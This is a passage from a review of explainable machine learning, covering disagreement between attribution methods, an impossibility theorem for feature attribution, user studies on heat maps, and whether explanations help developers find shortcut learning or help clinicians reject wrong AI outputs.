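A developer might instead check whether several explanation methods agree, but they often don't. In interviews for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% of the data scientists said they encountered conflicting explanations in their daily work. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) adds that data scientists have little evidence about which explanation to trust.

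Later work also found that explanation methods disagree. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a study of credit risk, SHAP and LIME agreed on eight of a model's ten most important features but ranked them differently, with a rank correlation of 0.43. LIME ranked whether the applicant owned her home outright first, while SHAP ranked it eleventh. *XALIGN* (2026) reports that two versions of SHAP and LIME sometimes disagree even about whether a feature raises or lowers the output. It recommends using such conflicts to decide where to look more closely, since they may arise where features interact or data are scarce.

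*XALIGN* also takes agreement between methods as evidence that an explanation isn't an artefact of one method, though not as proof that it is right. Methods can miss the same thing, as they did with the two pneumonia models that got identical scores. A single method can also give the same answer too readily across models. When *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) applied LIME to 27 models of wine quality, the same feature came out on top for practically every model and every wine. The paper doesn't count this as confirmation. Its other results are more favourable to attributions. About 14% of the applicable pairs of models failed a test of whether the scores correctly reflected how the two models respond to altered features. Results were similar for LIME and SHAP, and the paper concludes that the top features are right in most cases.

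Some disagreement between explanations reflects real differences between models, because equally good models can work differently. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared pairs of models with equivalent predictions on 20 datasets. In 76.8% of the pairs, at least one of the three most important SHAP features was different, and 8.0% had none of the three in common. Both explanations in a pair may be faithful, but a hospital that retrained its model could find the same case flagged for a different main reason.

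*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking method can avoid this when features are strongly correlated. Suppose fever and a blood marker for inflammation almost always rise together. One accurate model may rely mostly on the fever and another on the marker. A method that is faithful to both models must rank a different feature first for each, so its rankings change between models. A stable ranking must either be wrong about one of the models or leave the two features unranked. The paper recommends averaging over many models and not ranking strongly correlated features against each other. The result is more stable, but it describes a collection of models rather than the one that flagged the patient.

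### The impossibility theorem

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022; published in PNAS in 2024), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues asked what a reader can infer about a model from the scores alone. Suppose two pneumonia models read only the patient's temperature, and the baseline is a normal 37°C. Model C's output rises steadily from 0.2 at 37°C to 0.6 at 39°C and 0.8 at 40°C. Model D's output climbs from 0.2 at 37°C to 0.8 at 38°C, then falls to 0.6 at 39°C and 0.4 at 40°C. For a patient at 39°C, both models output 0.6, which is 0.4 above their output at the baseline. A complete method's scores add up to this difference, so any such method must give her temperature a score of 0.4 in both models. But C's output would rise if her fever got worse, while D's would fall, so a reader can't infer the direction of the change from the score alone.

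The theorem generalises this example to methods that are both complete and linear, such as Integrated Gradients and SHAP. Linearity means that if a model adds up separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function. The theorem also assumes that the baseline includes values outside the range the user is asking about. For someone interested in small changes around 39°C, 37°C is such a value. The family of possible models must also be flexible enough to bend between that range and the baseline, as ordinary neural networks of moderate size are.

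The proof takes any behaviour near the patient and any score, and constructs a model that has both. To give model D a score of 0.1, for example, we can keep the falling line around 39°C and raise the output at 37°C from 0.2 to 0.5. Linearity extends this to models with many features. So for any two behaviours a user might want to tell apart, there are models that differ in exactly that respect and have the same score. A test based only on the scores then satisfies

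$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

Sensitivity is the chance that the test reports the behaviour when the model has it, and specificity is the chance that the test does not report it when the model doesn't have it. Each is taken for the model where it is lowest. A coin flip gives 0.5 for both, which already reaches the limit.

This result means that, without knowing more about the model, a developer can't be sure that raising a feature with a positive score would raise the output, or that the model ignores a feature with a score of zero. Such conclusions could still usually be right, because real training might rarely produce models like D. According to *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025), results of this kind hold when the underlying assumptions are too general, so guarantees may still be possible for narrower families of models.

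Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also tested trained networks, ten for each of eight standard datasets. They used the scores to predict whether raising a feature slightly would increase the output more than lowering it would, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed near chance in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better than chance on some tabular datasets, but every method was near chance on images. The image tests treated single pixels as features, so they are weaker evidence about heat maps that a radiologist reads region by region.

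The theorem leaves some options open. If the model is linear, most attribution methods describe it correctly. Gradients are reliable for sufficiently small changes, and they do separate C from D, with 0.2 per degree for C and −0.2 for D. For larger changes, a developer can alter the feature and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues show that with $n$ randomly chosen changes she can detect a model's sensitivity to one feature with probability

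$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

and no false alarms. Here $\varepsilon$ is the smallest change in output that she cares about, $\delta$ is the largest change she makes to the feature, and $L$ is a limit on how fast the output can change. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, $\delta=0.05$ and $L=1$, five runs are enough for a 92% chance. The cost grows exponentially with the number of features, so ten pixels that might contain a watermark take roughly 20,000 runs. A developer can afford that once she has decided which pixels to test.

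### Are influence estimates accurate?

Influence estimates are easier to test, because a developer can compare them with the effect of retraining the model. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* made this comparison in 2020 on several image datasets and a small table of flower measurements. The estimates were fairly accurate for shallow networks and often wrong for deeper ones. Accuracy also varied a lot between test cases, and for some networks it depended on whether training had included weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

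In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022), Bae, Ng and colleagues argued that influence estimates shouldn't be judged against retraining without an example. They agreed that the estimates often match retraining poorly in neural networks. But they found that the estimates often come close to how the trained network would change if one example's effect were removed while its weights and predictions stayed near their current values. In their view, this is enough to find influential or mislabelled examples. If so, a developer can still use influence functions to decide which films to inspect first. But a hospital couldn't use the same estimate to claim that the model's verdict would have been different without a certain film.

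### Can people predict the model?

Even a faithful explanation may not help people understand the model. Researchers often measure understanding by asking people to predict the model's output for new cases, a task called forward simulation. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020), an early user study, used this task with photographs. The heat maps helped participants notice some features that the network was sensitive to, but gave them very limited help in predicting the network's output for new images.

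Photographs make such results hard to interpret. People can recognise what is in the picture without the map, and maps from different methods differ in appearance as well as in faithfulness. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoided both problems by using made-up data. The researchers showed 200 people jagged curves that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes. Each curve contained either a peak (class A) or a valley (class B) in a short stretch at a random place, among random ups and downs of similar size. A heat map covered 100% of this stretch for some participants, and was shifted sideways for others to cover only 85%, 70% or 55%. Everyone practised predicting the AI's answer on 20 curves, seeing its answer after each prediction, and then predicted 20 more without feedback.

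| Overlap of heat map with the right place | Mean accuracy (guessing gives 50%) | Participants who described the rule correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% than at 100%, and a further drop to 55% made no meaningful difference. That suggests a threshold somewhere above 70%, but the experiment doesn't show where. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive, since the data fit anything from a loss of 15 percentage points to a gain of 2.

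Some participants learned the pattern and others didn't, which the averages don't show. With fully correct maps, 23 of 51 participants predicted at least 16 of the 20 curves correctly, while many of the others stayed near chance. When the maps were only 70% or 55% correct, nobody got more than 15 right. So less accurate maps seem to have reduced the number of people who learned the pattern, with the rest guessing as before.

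More than half of the participants with perfect maps fell short of 16, and the study can't show why. The map showed them where to look but not what to look for, such as a peak or a trend, so they had to find the rule themselves. Some apparently considered only the colours, since 23 people across the four groups described only the heat map when Baer and colleagues asked what pattern the AI used. Good predictors didn't always know the rule, either. Of the 23 good predictors with perfect maps, 12 described it correctly and 9 described a wrong one, although a pattern like this is hard to put into words.

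Participants also judged their own understanding poorly. In the 55% group, where accuracy was barely above chance, 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% in the group with perfect maps. So asking radiologists whether a heat map is clear would be a weak test of whether they have learned anything from it.

The task was artificial, with one simple rule and about twelve minutes of work, so the results may not apply to experts such as radiologists, who bring years of training to an X-ray. No group worked without a heat map, so we don't know whether the worst maps were useless or misleading. The 70% figure also can't serve as a pass mark for real methods, because their errors may look quite different from a map shifted sideways.

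Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *CoAX*, studied how people reason with attributions. They first asked 20 students to think aloud while using five features to predict an AI's classifications, such as whether a wine was of high or low quality. Some students saw signed bars, which showed whether each feature counted for or against the prediction, and all of them learned to add the bars up. Others saw bars that showed only how important each feature was. Some of them recalled earlier wines with similar values for the important features, and some guessed the missing signs and added the bars. A few compared the lengths of the bars and ignored the wine's actual values, which is a mistake because a feature's importance depends on its value.

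Rawshan and colleagues then tested 335 people online. In general, those who could see signed bars while predicting the AI's output did significantly better than those who had never seen an explanation. But the bars nearly revealed the answer, because anyone who adds them up can tell the likely class without knowing why a feature counts for or against it. This may be why the result looks much more encouraging than that of the experiment with curves. The simulated users that Rawshan and colleagues built from their data fit this interpretation, since more practice examples did not change their accuracy with signed bars. Radiologists usually see the AI's output anyway, so being able to reconstruct it doesn't help them.

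The trials without explanations are more informative. People who had practised with either kind of bars still predicted better than those who had never had any, so they had learned something about the model. But the researchers estimate that only 32% to 65% of those trained on signed bars kept weighing each feature's effect from memory. The others relied on a few features that seemed to matter in general, as did people who had never seen an explanation. The researchers inferred these strategies from a model of the participants' choices, and had already excluded 165 people who failed a comprehension test.

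### What faithfulness is needed for

A developer who retrains a model because of a heat map needs that map to be faithful, and so does a hospital that uses one to justify a flag to a patient. Whether a map is faithful depends on the question it is used to answer. The score of 0.4 for models C and D accurately measures how far the patient's temperature raised the output above the baseline, and is misleading only when someone reads it as the effect of a further rise in temperature. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question first and then choosing a method that answers it directly, which often means changing the input and running the model again.

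Faithfulness alone isn't enough because the reader still has to infer a rule from a location or a score, and then judge whether the rule is good. Baer and colleagues' experiment tested only the first of these steps. Their simulated AI always used the right pattern, so a map that correctly described the AI also correctly described the task. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether people would notice a bad rule if a faithful map showed them one.

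## Can they reveal a fault nobody suspected?

Researchers have used explanations to show that several models relied on spurious signals, but in most of these cases they had planted the fault themselves or already had a good idea of what it was. A developer who receives a new pneumonia model may not know that anything is wrong with it, let alone that she should look for the marks of a portable X-ray machine.

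### Wolves, horses, X-rays and spam

The best-known example is a classifier that tells wolves from huskies. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately made it faulty by training it on 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Eight predictions were correct, and the two mistakes were a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. Ten students trusted the model to work in the real world, and 12 mentioned snow as a possible factor in its predictions. After the students saw LIME explanations for the same photographs, only 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

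The explanations probably helped, but nearly half of the students had thought of snow without them, and both of the classifier's mistakes were clues to it. All 27 students saw the explanations, so we can't tell how many would have thought of snow on a second look without them. *LIMEtree* (2020) also gives a reason to doubt that LIME can show the importance of snow in the husky photograph. If the software hides a patch of snow by filling it with its average colour, the patch turns off-white and still looks like snow. The classifier's behaviour on the 60 other photographs is better evidence that it relied on snow.

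Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, found a fault that nobody had planted. They compared two accurate image classifiers on a public collection of 9,963 photographs, using layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a model's output back through the model and divides it among the pixels. For horse pictures, one classifier's heat maps highlighted the horse and rider, while the other's highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a source tag. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), these tags came from copyright watermarks on photographs from Flickr. Cutting out the tag weakened the second classifier's decision, and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed its answer from "car" to "horse".

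This is the best evidence that a heat map can reveal an unsuspected fault, because nobody had noticed the tag before. But the tag was a small, visible object in the corner of the images the researchers were inspecting, and they had a second model to compare. They looked through the second model's heat maps for all 20 categories and still missed a less obvious fault in it. That model needed square images, so software had padded the borders, and the model was using the plain blue padding to recognise aeroplanes. Lapuschkin and colleagues discovered this only when they had software group the heat maps by similarity, which left them a few groups to examine. Changing the padding strongly affected the model's output.

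Researchers suspected the fault in COVID-19 models before they found it. According to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, some wondered whether the many new models were using arrows and other irrelevant features. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, noticed that the training data made this likely. They rebuilt a typical dataset, in which the 408 positive X-rays came from published figures and websites and the 112,120 negative ones came from a single American hospital. Any difference between the two sources therefore predicted the diagnosis. Models trained on these X-rays lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from elsewhere.

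The saliency maps helped DeGrave and colleagues work out which shortcuts the models were using. The maps often highlighted the letters that mark the patient's left or right side, arrows, and the edges of the film. To test the letters, the researchers swapped them between positive and negative films, which changed the output significantly more than swapping random patches of the same size. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* later found that maps highlighted monitor wires, tubes and annotations, but describes these only as "possibly" shortcuts. Showing that the models relied on them would require a test like the swap as well as the maps.

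Influence functions can help a reviewer find mislabelled data when the reviewer suspects only that some labels are wrong. Koh and Liang flipped the labels on 10% of 4,147 emails for a spam filter. They ranked the emails by how strongly each one influenced the model's loss on that same email, and simulated a reviewer who went down the list and corrected every wrong label. This repaired the data with fewer checks than a random order or a ranking by training loss. *Interpreting Black Box Predictions using Fisher Kernels* (2018) reports better results on the same emails with a different method, but it also simulates the reviewer. A real reviewer would overlook some errors, particularly on X-rays whose correct label is debatable.

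In a second experiment, Koh and Liang planted a fault in a model that predicts whether diabetic patients will return to hospital. They removed 20 of the 24 young children from the training data, which left four, three of whom had been readmitted. The model then made many mistakes about other children. Its coefficients didn't clearly reveal the fault, since 14 of the 127 features had larger coefficients than the feature for being a child. But when Koh and Liang examined a wrong prediction about a child, the four children in the training data had influenced it 30 to 40 times as much as anyone else. A developer who began with an adult patient might never have noticed those four children.

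### A test with planted signals

In *Post hoc explanations may be ineffective for detecting unknown spurious correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations help when a developer doesn't know what to look for. They trained models to estimate the stage of bone development from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays and identify dog breeds from photographs. They planted one of three signals in the training images for a single class: a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background. For example, a tag might appear only on the hand X-rays of children before puberty.

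To make sure that a model really relied on its signal, they calculated a spurious score:

$$P\big(f(x+c)=j\ \big|\ f(x)\neq j\big)$$

Here $x$ is an image without the signal, $x+c$ is the same image with the signal added, and $j$ is the class that had the signal in training. If a model puts 200 untagged films in classes other than "pre-puberty", and adding the tag moves 180 of them to "pre-puberty", its score is 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues counted a model as defective if its score was above 0.85, and as sound if its score was below 0.1 for every signal and class.

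They then compared heat maps using an index of visual similarity, on which identical maps score 1. They made three comparisons:

- **Known signal:** the defective model's map for an image with the signal, against an ideal map that marks only the signal. A high value is good.
- **Cause for concern:** the defective model's map against the sound model's, for an image without the signal. A high value is bad, because a developer who has only such images would see nothing unusual.
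- **False alarm:** the same two models' maps for an image with the signal. A high value is bad, because the sound model then seems to rely on the signal too.

The table below gives the results for the hand X-rays. In each cell, the first figure is the range for plain gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, and the second is for guided backpropagation.

| Comparison | Tag | Blur |
|---|---|---|
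| Known signal | 0.65–0.67; 0.81 | 0.19–0.21; 0.13 |
| Cause for concern | 0.35–0.39; 0.75 | 0.24–0.29; 0.64 |
| False alarm | 0.51–0.55; 0.68 | 0.47–0.49; 0.51 |

Adebayo and colleagues treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. By that standard, the maps showed the tag fairly well when it was in the image, but mostly failed to show the blur. They also gave false alarms, since the maps from the model without the fault still had a similarity of 0.46 to 0.61 to the ideal map for the tag. A developer who sees a tag highlighted therefore can't conclude that the model relies on it.

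The researchers also conclude that the maps don't reveal signals the developer doesn't know about. The figures for guided backpropagation fit this conclusion, since its maps for ordinary films looked much the same whether or not the model was defective. With the other methods, maps from the sound and defective models were only weakly similar, but a developer would rarely have a sound version of the model for comparison. Retraining alone can also change a map, so a difference wouldn't necessarily mean the model had a fault.

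A heat map also can't highlight something that isn't in the image. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) illustrates this with a classifier that had learned to recognise sheep by a patch added to their pictures. It often mistook sheep without the patch for cows. Grad-CAM couldn't explain such an error, because the patch's absence had caused it. The paper recommends tracing the error back to the training images instead. In Adebayo and colleagues' experiments, this kind of tracing did bring up more training images with the signal when the model was defective. But they stress that the developer has to start from a suitable image, and choosing one requires knowing what the signal is.

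They also tested TCAV, a concept-based explanation method that measures how much a class depends on a concept that a person has chosen, such as "wrist" or "hospital tag". TCAV uses a set of images that show the concept to find the direction in the network's internal values that separates these images from others. It then measures how the class score responds to a step in that direction. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when they tested for them, and seemed to give fewer false alarms than heat maps. It was poor at detecting the blur, even when they tested for it. When they tested only medical concepts, such as the finger joints and the wrist, the results for defective and sound models looked alike.

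### What 200 people made of the explanations

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). They warned only some participants about possible spurious signals. About half of the participants had trained a model before, but only 51 described themselves as machine-learning researchers or practitioners. The table shows the median ratings.

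| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Defective model, no warning | Defective model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The researchers conclude that participants rejected the defective model only when they had both a warning and concept scores. That is correct if rejection means a median rating below the midpoint. But even without a warning, all three kinds of explanation lowered the rating from 4 to 3, each a statistically significant drop. If a hospital's reviewers moved from near approval to the midpoint, the hospital might well order more tests before using the model.

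A lower rating for the defective model is useful only if people still rate the sound model higher. With influential training images, ratings for both models fell to 3, so the images seem to have made people warier in general. With either heat maps or concept scores, people rated the sound model one point higher than the defective one, whether or not they had been warned. For people with concept scores, the warning lowered both ratings by a point. So the rejection the researchers emphasise may partly reflect greater caution rather than better detection. Medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to be sure, and a rating can't show whether someone had identified the signal.

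The warning alone didn't help, since people who were warned but shown no explanations still gave the defective model a 4. People seem to need a suspicion to make use of the evidence, and they may also need some evidence to make use of a general suspicion.

### What a trained classifier can find

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) argue that some explanations do contain information about unknown signals. They criticise Adebayo and colleagues' measures for barely distinguishing good explanations from useless ones. In a test with artificial heat maps, perfect maps scored 1.000 for detecting a known signal and pure noise scored 0.965.

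The Explainer Divergence Score measures how accurately a classifier, used in place of a human reader, can tell from one explanation whether it came from a defective model. A score of 0.5 is chance. For each kind of signal, the researchers trained 100 models that relied on it, which counted as defective, and 100 that didn't, all on pictures of simple shapes. They trained the classifier on explanations from 70 models of each kind and tested it on explanations from the remaining 60 models. Because the test models were new to the classifier, it couldn't succeed by memorising the quirks of particular training runs.

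The classifier identified defective models from Integrated Gradients maps with an accuracy of 0.987 to 1.00 when the images showed three-dimensional shapes, and 0.72 to 0.83 when they showed flat ones. For flat shapes, accuracy was somewhat higher with influential examples (0.80 to 0.89). When the maps were of images that didn't contain the signal and came from a class that had never had it, accuracy was still at least 0.98 for three-dimensional shapes, but only 0.59 to 0.69 for flat ones. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in such maps that would obviously alert a person, although this is their own judgement and not the result of a user study.

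Both papers can be right, because an explanation can contain information that its reader can't extract. Suppose defective models' maps are slightly fainter along one edge. The classifier can learn this from the maps of 140 models labeled as defective or sound. A developer with only one model doesn't know how bright that edge would be if the model were sound.

Cardozo and colleagues also knew about the signal beforehand. Their classifier didn't need an image that contained the signal, but it had learned from models that they had deliberately given that fault. A developer could similarly train extra pneumonia models on films with and without portable-machine marks, then use their maps to build a detector, but she would already have to suspect the marks. The experiments don't show whether a detector trained on one signal would detect another.

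### Newer tools and the question of repair

Several recent tools automate part of the search, as grouping heat maps did for the aeroplanes. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) divides images into blocks, ranks the blocks by their attributions and uses statistical tests to compare the rankings of three models over a whole dataset. This method suits a tag that is always in the same corner. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) points out that adding up attributions over a dataset assumes the cue has a fixed position, and deals with unknown cues that may vary from image to image.

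In *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) cut out the audio segments that explain a classifier's decisions and have language models that can process audio describe them. Another language model extracts the concepts that recur, and a person reviews the list. This seems a better use of a person's time than looking at hundreds of separate explanations. A reviewer who reads that a "dog" classifier often responds to traffic noise can recognize the fault without having suspected it, provided she knows enough about the task to see that traffic is irrelevant and the software can describe the signal.

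*Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) planted coughs in the training data of a model that recognises emotions in speech. The explanations located the coughs well, with an average score of 0.92, where 0.5 is chance. The paper says that they would expose such a problem even if nobody knew about it, which is plausible because a listener would recognise a cough as irrelevant. But the experiment didn't test whether an unsuspecting person would notice the problem. In the example the paper shows, the model trained on clean data also gave the cough some importance, so a highlighted cough wouldn't prove that the training data were at fault.

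Recent studies with students and practitioners often measure preference or trust rather than repair. In *HiBug2* (2025), four practitioners used two tools to find groups of images on which a bear classifier did badly. All four preferred the newer tool, but this doesn't show whether they fixed the classifier. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated how sufficient heat maps were and how much the maps made them trust the classification. High trust would be the wrong reaction to a defective model. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) comes closer to real debugging, because six computer science students marked which of a model's concepts were spurious as part of a method that removes such concepts and retrains the model. However, the students knew they were looking for spurious concepts, so they already suspected a fault,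 though not a particular one.

In an older experiment, from 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues had people use explanations to improve a text classifier that distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. The classifier was 94.0% accurate on posts from the same collection but only 57.3% accurate on religious and atheist websites, because it relied on authors' names and message headers. Online workers with no expertise in machine learning marked which of the words highlighted by LIME should not count. The researchers retrained the classifier without those words and gave new workers the results, for three rounds in all. Each chain of successive workers spent about 11 minutes in total, and the classifiers became much more accurate on the websites, which the workers had never seen.

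Nobody had told the workers which words were the problem, so this is evidence that explanations can help with debugging. But the workers knew they were looking for words to delete, and an author's name obviously has nothing to do with atheism. A radiologist would find it harder to decide whether a highlighted area near the edge of a lung is a shortcut or a sign of disease.

A fault can also be hard to fix after it has been found. Deleting a word from a text classifier is easy, but a pneumonia model could still recognise a portable X-ray by its exposure if someone erased the label. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (2026) compares correction methods when there is very little data and a strong spurious correlation, conditions it describes as realistic in safety-critical work. If almost every pneumonia film in the training data came from a portable machine, the model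 would have few counterexamples to learn from.

### From a suspicion to a test

The evidence supports using explanations within a procedure that starts with a hypothesis. For the pneumonia model, a developer could proceed as follows:

1. **Form a hypothesis.** She looks at where the films came from, whether accuracy falls at another hospital and which patients the model gets wrong. If most of the pneumonia films came from portable machines, their marks are an obvious suspect. Groups of similar heat maps may suggest others.
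2. **Choose images that contain the suspected signal.** Adebayo and colleagues recommend calculating attributions for such images and for the class that the signal accompanies, which here means films with portable marks and the score for pneumonia. For a concept-based method, she needs to include the marks among the concepts she tests. For influential examples, she should start from a film that has them.
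3. **Change the signal and run the model again.** She adds the marks to films that lack them and removes them from films that have them. As a control, she changes random patches of the same size, as DeGrave and colleagues did. The share of predictions that switch to pneumonia when she adds the marks is the model's spurious score.

*UNMASK* (2026), a tool for text classifiers, uses a similar division. It first looks for features that correlate with the labels in the training data, then tests which ones the model relies on. The developer should also repeat the third step after retraining, because better accuracy on the original films wouldn't show that the fault was gone. Even accuracy at a new hospital wouldn't be enough to show this, since DeGrave and colleagues found that some shortcuts, such as patient positioning, also work at other hospitals.

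The explanation is most useful for narrowing down what to change, since nobody can test every possible alteration of an X-ray. If the developer already suspects a specific fault, she may not need a heat map, and one that shows nothing wrong shouldn't reassure her. In Adebayo and colleagues' experiments, the maps mostly failed to show the blurred background, but blurring the backgrounds of ordinary images and running the model again revealed the fault at once.

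## Do they help people reject wrong outputs?

Adding an explanation to an AI's answer makes people only slightly more accurate, on average, than showing them the answer alone. For oversight, this average matters less than what people do when the AI is wrong. In the medical experiments where those cases can be examined separately, explanations did not clearly make people reject more of the AI's mistakes. Showing people similar cases looks more promising, but the best evidence for it comes from mushroom identification rather than medicine.

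### The average gain

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combines the results of 33 studies from 27 articles. In each study, separate groups of people used different kinds of help to make decisions that were either right or wrong. Haag left out experiments in which people predict the model's output, like the one by Baer and colleagues, so the results are about people doing the task itself.

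The studies used many different tasks, so Haag converted each result to a standardised mean difference, which is the difference between two groups' average accuracy divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much accuracy varies between individuals). People who saw an AI's answers with explanations were more accurate than people with no help, by a pooled difference of 0.52 (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.76; 4,589 participants). Their advantage over people who saw only the AI's answers was 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16; 7,706 participants). If accuracy had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, these would be gains of about 5 points and 1 point. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the AI's answer rather than the explanation. A 2022 meta-analysis of nine articles found a similarly small gain from explanations, but the gain was not statistically significant.

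Even the gain of 0.09 may be too high, because studies with a higher risk of bias reported larger effects. Haag rated this risk by checking, for example, whether the researchers explained how they assigned people to groups and whether they excluded many participants from the analysis.

| Explained AI compared with AI alone | Pooled difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
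| Low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| High risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |
| All except high risk | 0.07 | −0.01 to 0.15 |
| Attributions | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| Examples | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| Counterfactuals | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

Without the high-risk studies, the gain is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Haag found no sign that researchers had left unfavourable results unpublished, so the problem seems to be how they ran or reported some of the studies.

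The type of explanation made no significant difference. Only attributions did significantly better than AI alone, but they may not be the best type, because the interval for examples is so wide that examples could be twice as helpful as attributions, or harmful. The meta-analysis can't show which type people should get, and a direct comparison within one experiment is more informative.

The results also varied more between studies than chance would explain. Five unusual comparisons accounted for most of this variation, and the pooled difference was still 0.10 without them. So explanations may raise or lower accuracy a lot in a few settings, depending partly on the task, but in most they change it very little.

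### What average accuracy hides

Haag's measure is the share of decisions that are correct. When a person can only accept or reject a yes-or-no output, this share is

$$\text{accuracy}=p\,a+(1-p)(1-o)$$

Here $p$ is the share of the AI's outputs that are correct, $a$ is the share of correct outputs the person accepts, and $o$, her rate of over-reliance, is the share of wrong outputs she accepts.

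Suppose a classifier labels 100 X-rays, 80 of them correctly. Without explanations, a radiologist accepts 64 of the correct labels and rejects 10 of the 20 wrong ones, so she is right 74 times. With heat maps, she accepts 70 of the correct labels but rejects only 6 of the wrong ones, so she is right 76 times. Her accuracy rises by 2 points, but her over-reliance, the share of wrong labels she accepts, rises from 50% to 70%.

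This can happen easily when the AI is good. An explanation that makes people more accepting in general will raise accuracy as long as

$$p\,\Delta a>(1-p)\,\Delta o$$

where $\Delta$ stands for the change in each rate. If 80% of the outputs are correct, one more point of acceptance for correct outputs makes up for as much as four more points of over-reliance. For the chest X-ray classifiers that Chapagai and colleagues tested, about half of the flags were false alarms, so the trade-off for those flags would be roughly one to one.

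Some studies report how often people agreed with the AI but don't report results for wrong outputs separately. Agreement equals $p\,a+(1-p)\,o$, so it can be combined with accuracy to work out what changed. If agreement rises by $A$ points and accuracy by $B$ points, and the AI's answers stay the same, then for every 100 cases people accepted $(A+B)/2$ more correct outputs and $(A-B)/2$ more wrong ones. In the example above, agreement rises by 10 points and accuracy by 2, so people accepted 6 more correct verdicts and 4 more wrong ones.

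### Heat maps when the AI is wrong

In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when the AI makes many mistakes. The experiment used 21 X-ray examinations of hands and arms. Their classifier had done well in the laboratory but was right about only 12 of these. In 2021, 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones each assessed three examinations. They first decided on their own whether an X-ray showed an abnormality. They decided again after seeing a heat map, and finally saw the AI's verdict and its confidence as a percentage. The table shows their average accuracy.

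| | Before any help | After the heat map | After the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right, all participants | 49.2% | 49.2% | 62.6% |
| AI wrong, all participants | 62.3% | 58.8% | 57.5% |
| AI wrong, students | 59.0% | 53.3% | 49.4% |
| AI wrong, qualified radiographers | 68.6% | 65.5% | 64.3% |

When the AI was right, the heat map alone made no difference, but the AI's verdict then raised accuracy by about 13 points, a statistically significant improvement. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell slightly after the heat map and again after the verdict, though the decline was not statistically significant. Students' accuracy fell more than that of qualified radiographers.

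On examinations that really showed an abnormality, however, participants were significantly less accurate after seeing the heat map. Their accuracy fell from about 66% to 58%, before the verdict raised it to 72%. Maps that highlighted the wrong place, or nothing in particular, may have led some participants to doubt an abnormality they had already seen.

The experiment can't show how a heat map and a verdict work together, because nobody saw the verdict without having seen the map first. Conditions were also far from clinical. About 43% of participants viewed the X-rays on their phones, which may explain why accuracy was low even without the AI.

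Sümer, Huber and colleagues (2025) directly compared AI help with and without explanations in *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, a preprint about diagnosing genetic syndromes from photographs of faces. They showed 31 medical geneticists 18 photographs and asked them to choose one of five syndromes or "unaffected". The geneticists answered first on their own and then again with help from an AI. Eighteen of them saw only the AI's probabilities for each option, while the other 13 also saw a saliency map and scores for how much the eyes, nose and mouth had contributed. The researchers deliberately included mistakes, so the AI was right about two photographs of each syndrome and wrong about one.

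When the AI was right, the geneticists gained about 19 correct answers per 100 without the explanations and 15 with them, a difference that was not significant. When the AI was wrong, they lost about 21 per 100 in both groups. There was no sign that the explanations protected them from the AI's mistakes, although the groups were too small to rule out a moderate effect.

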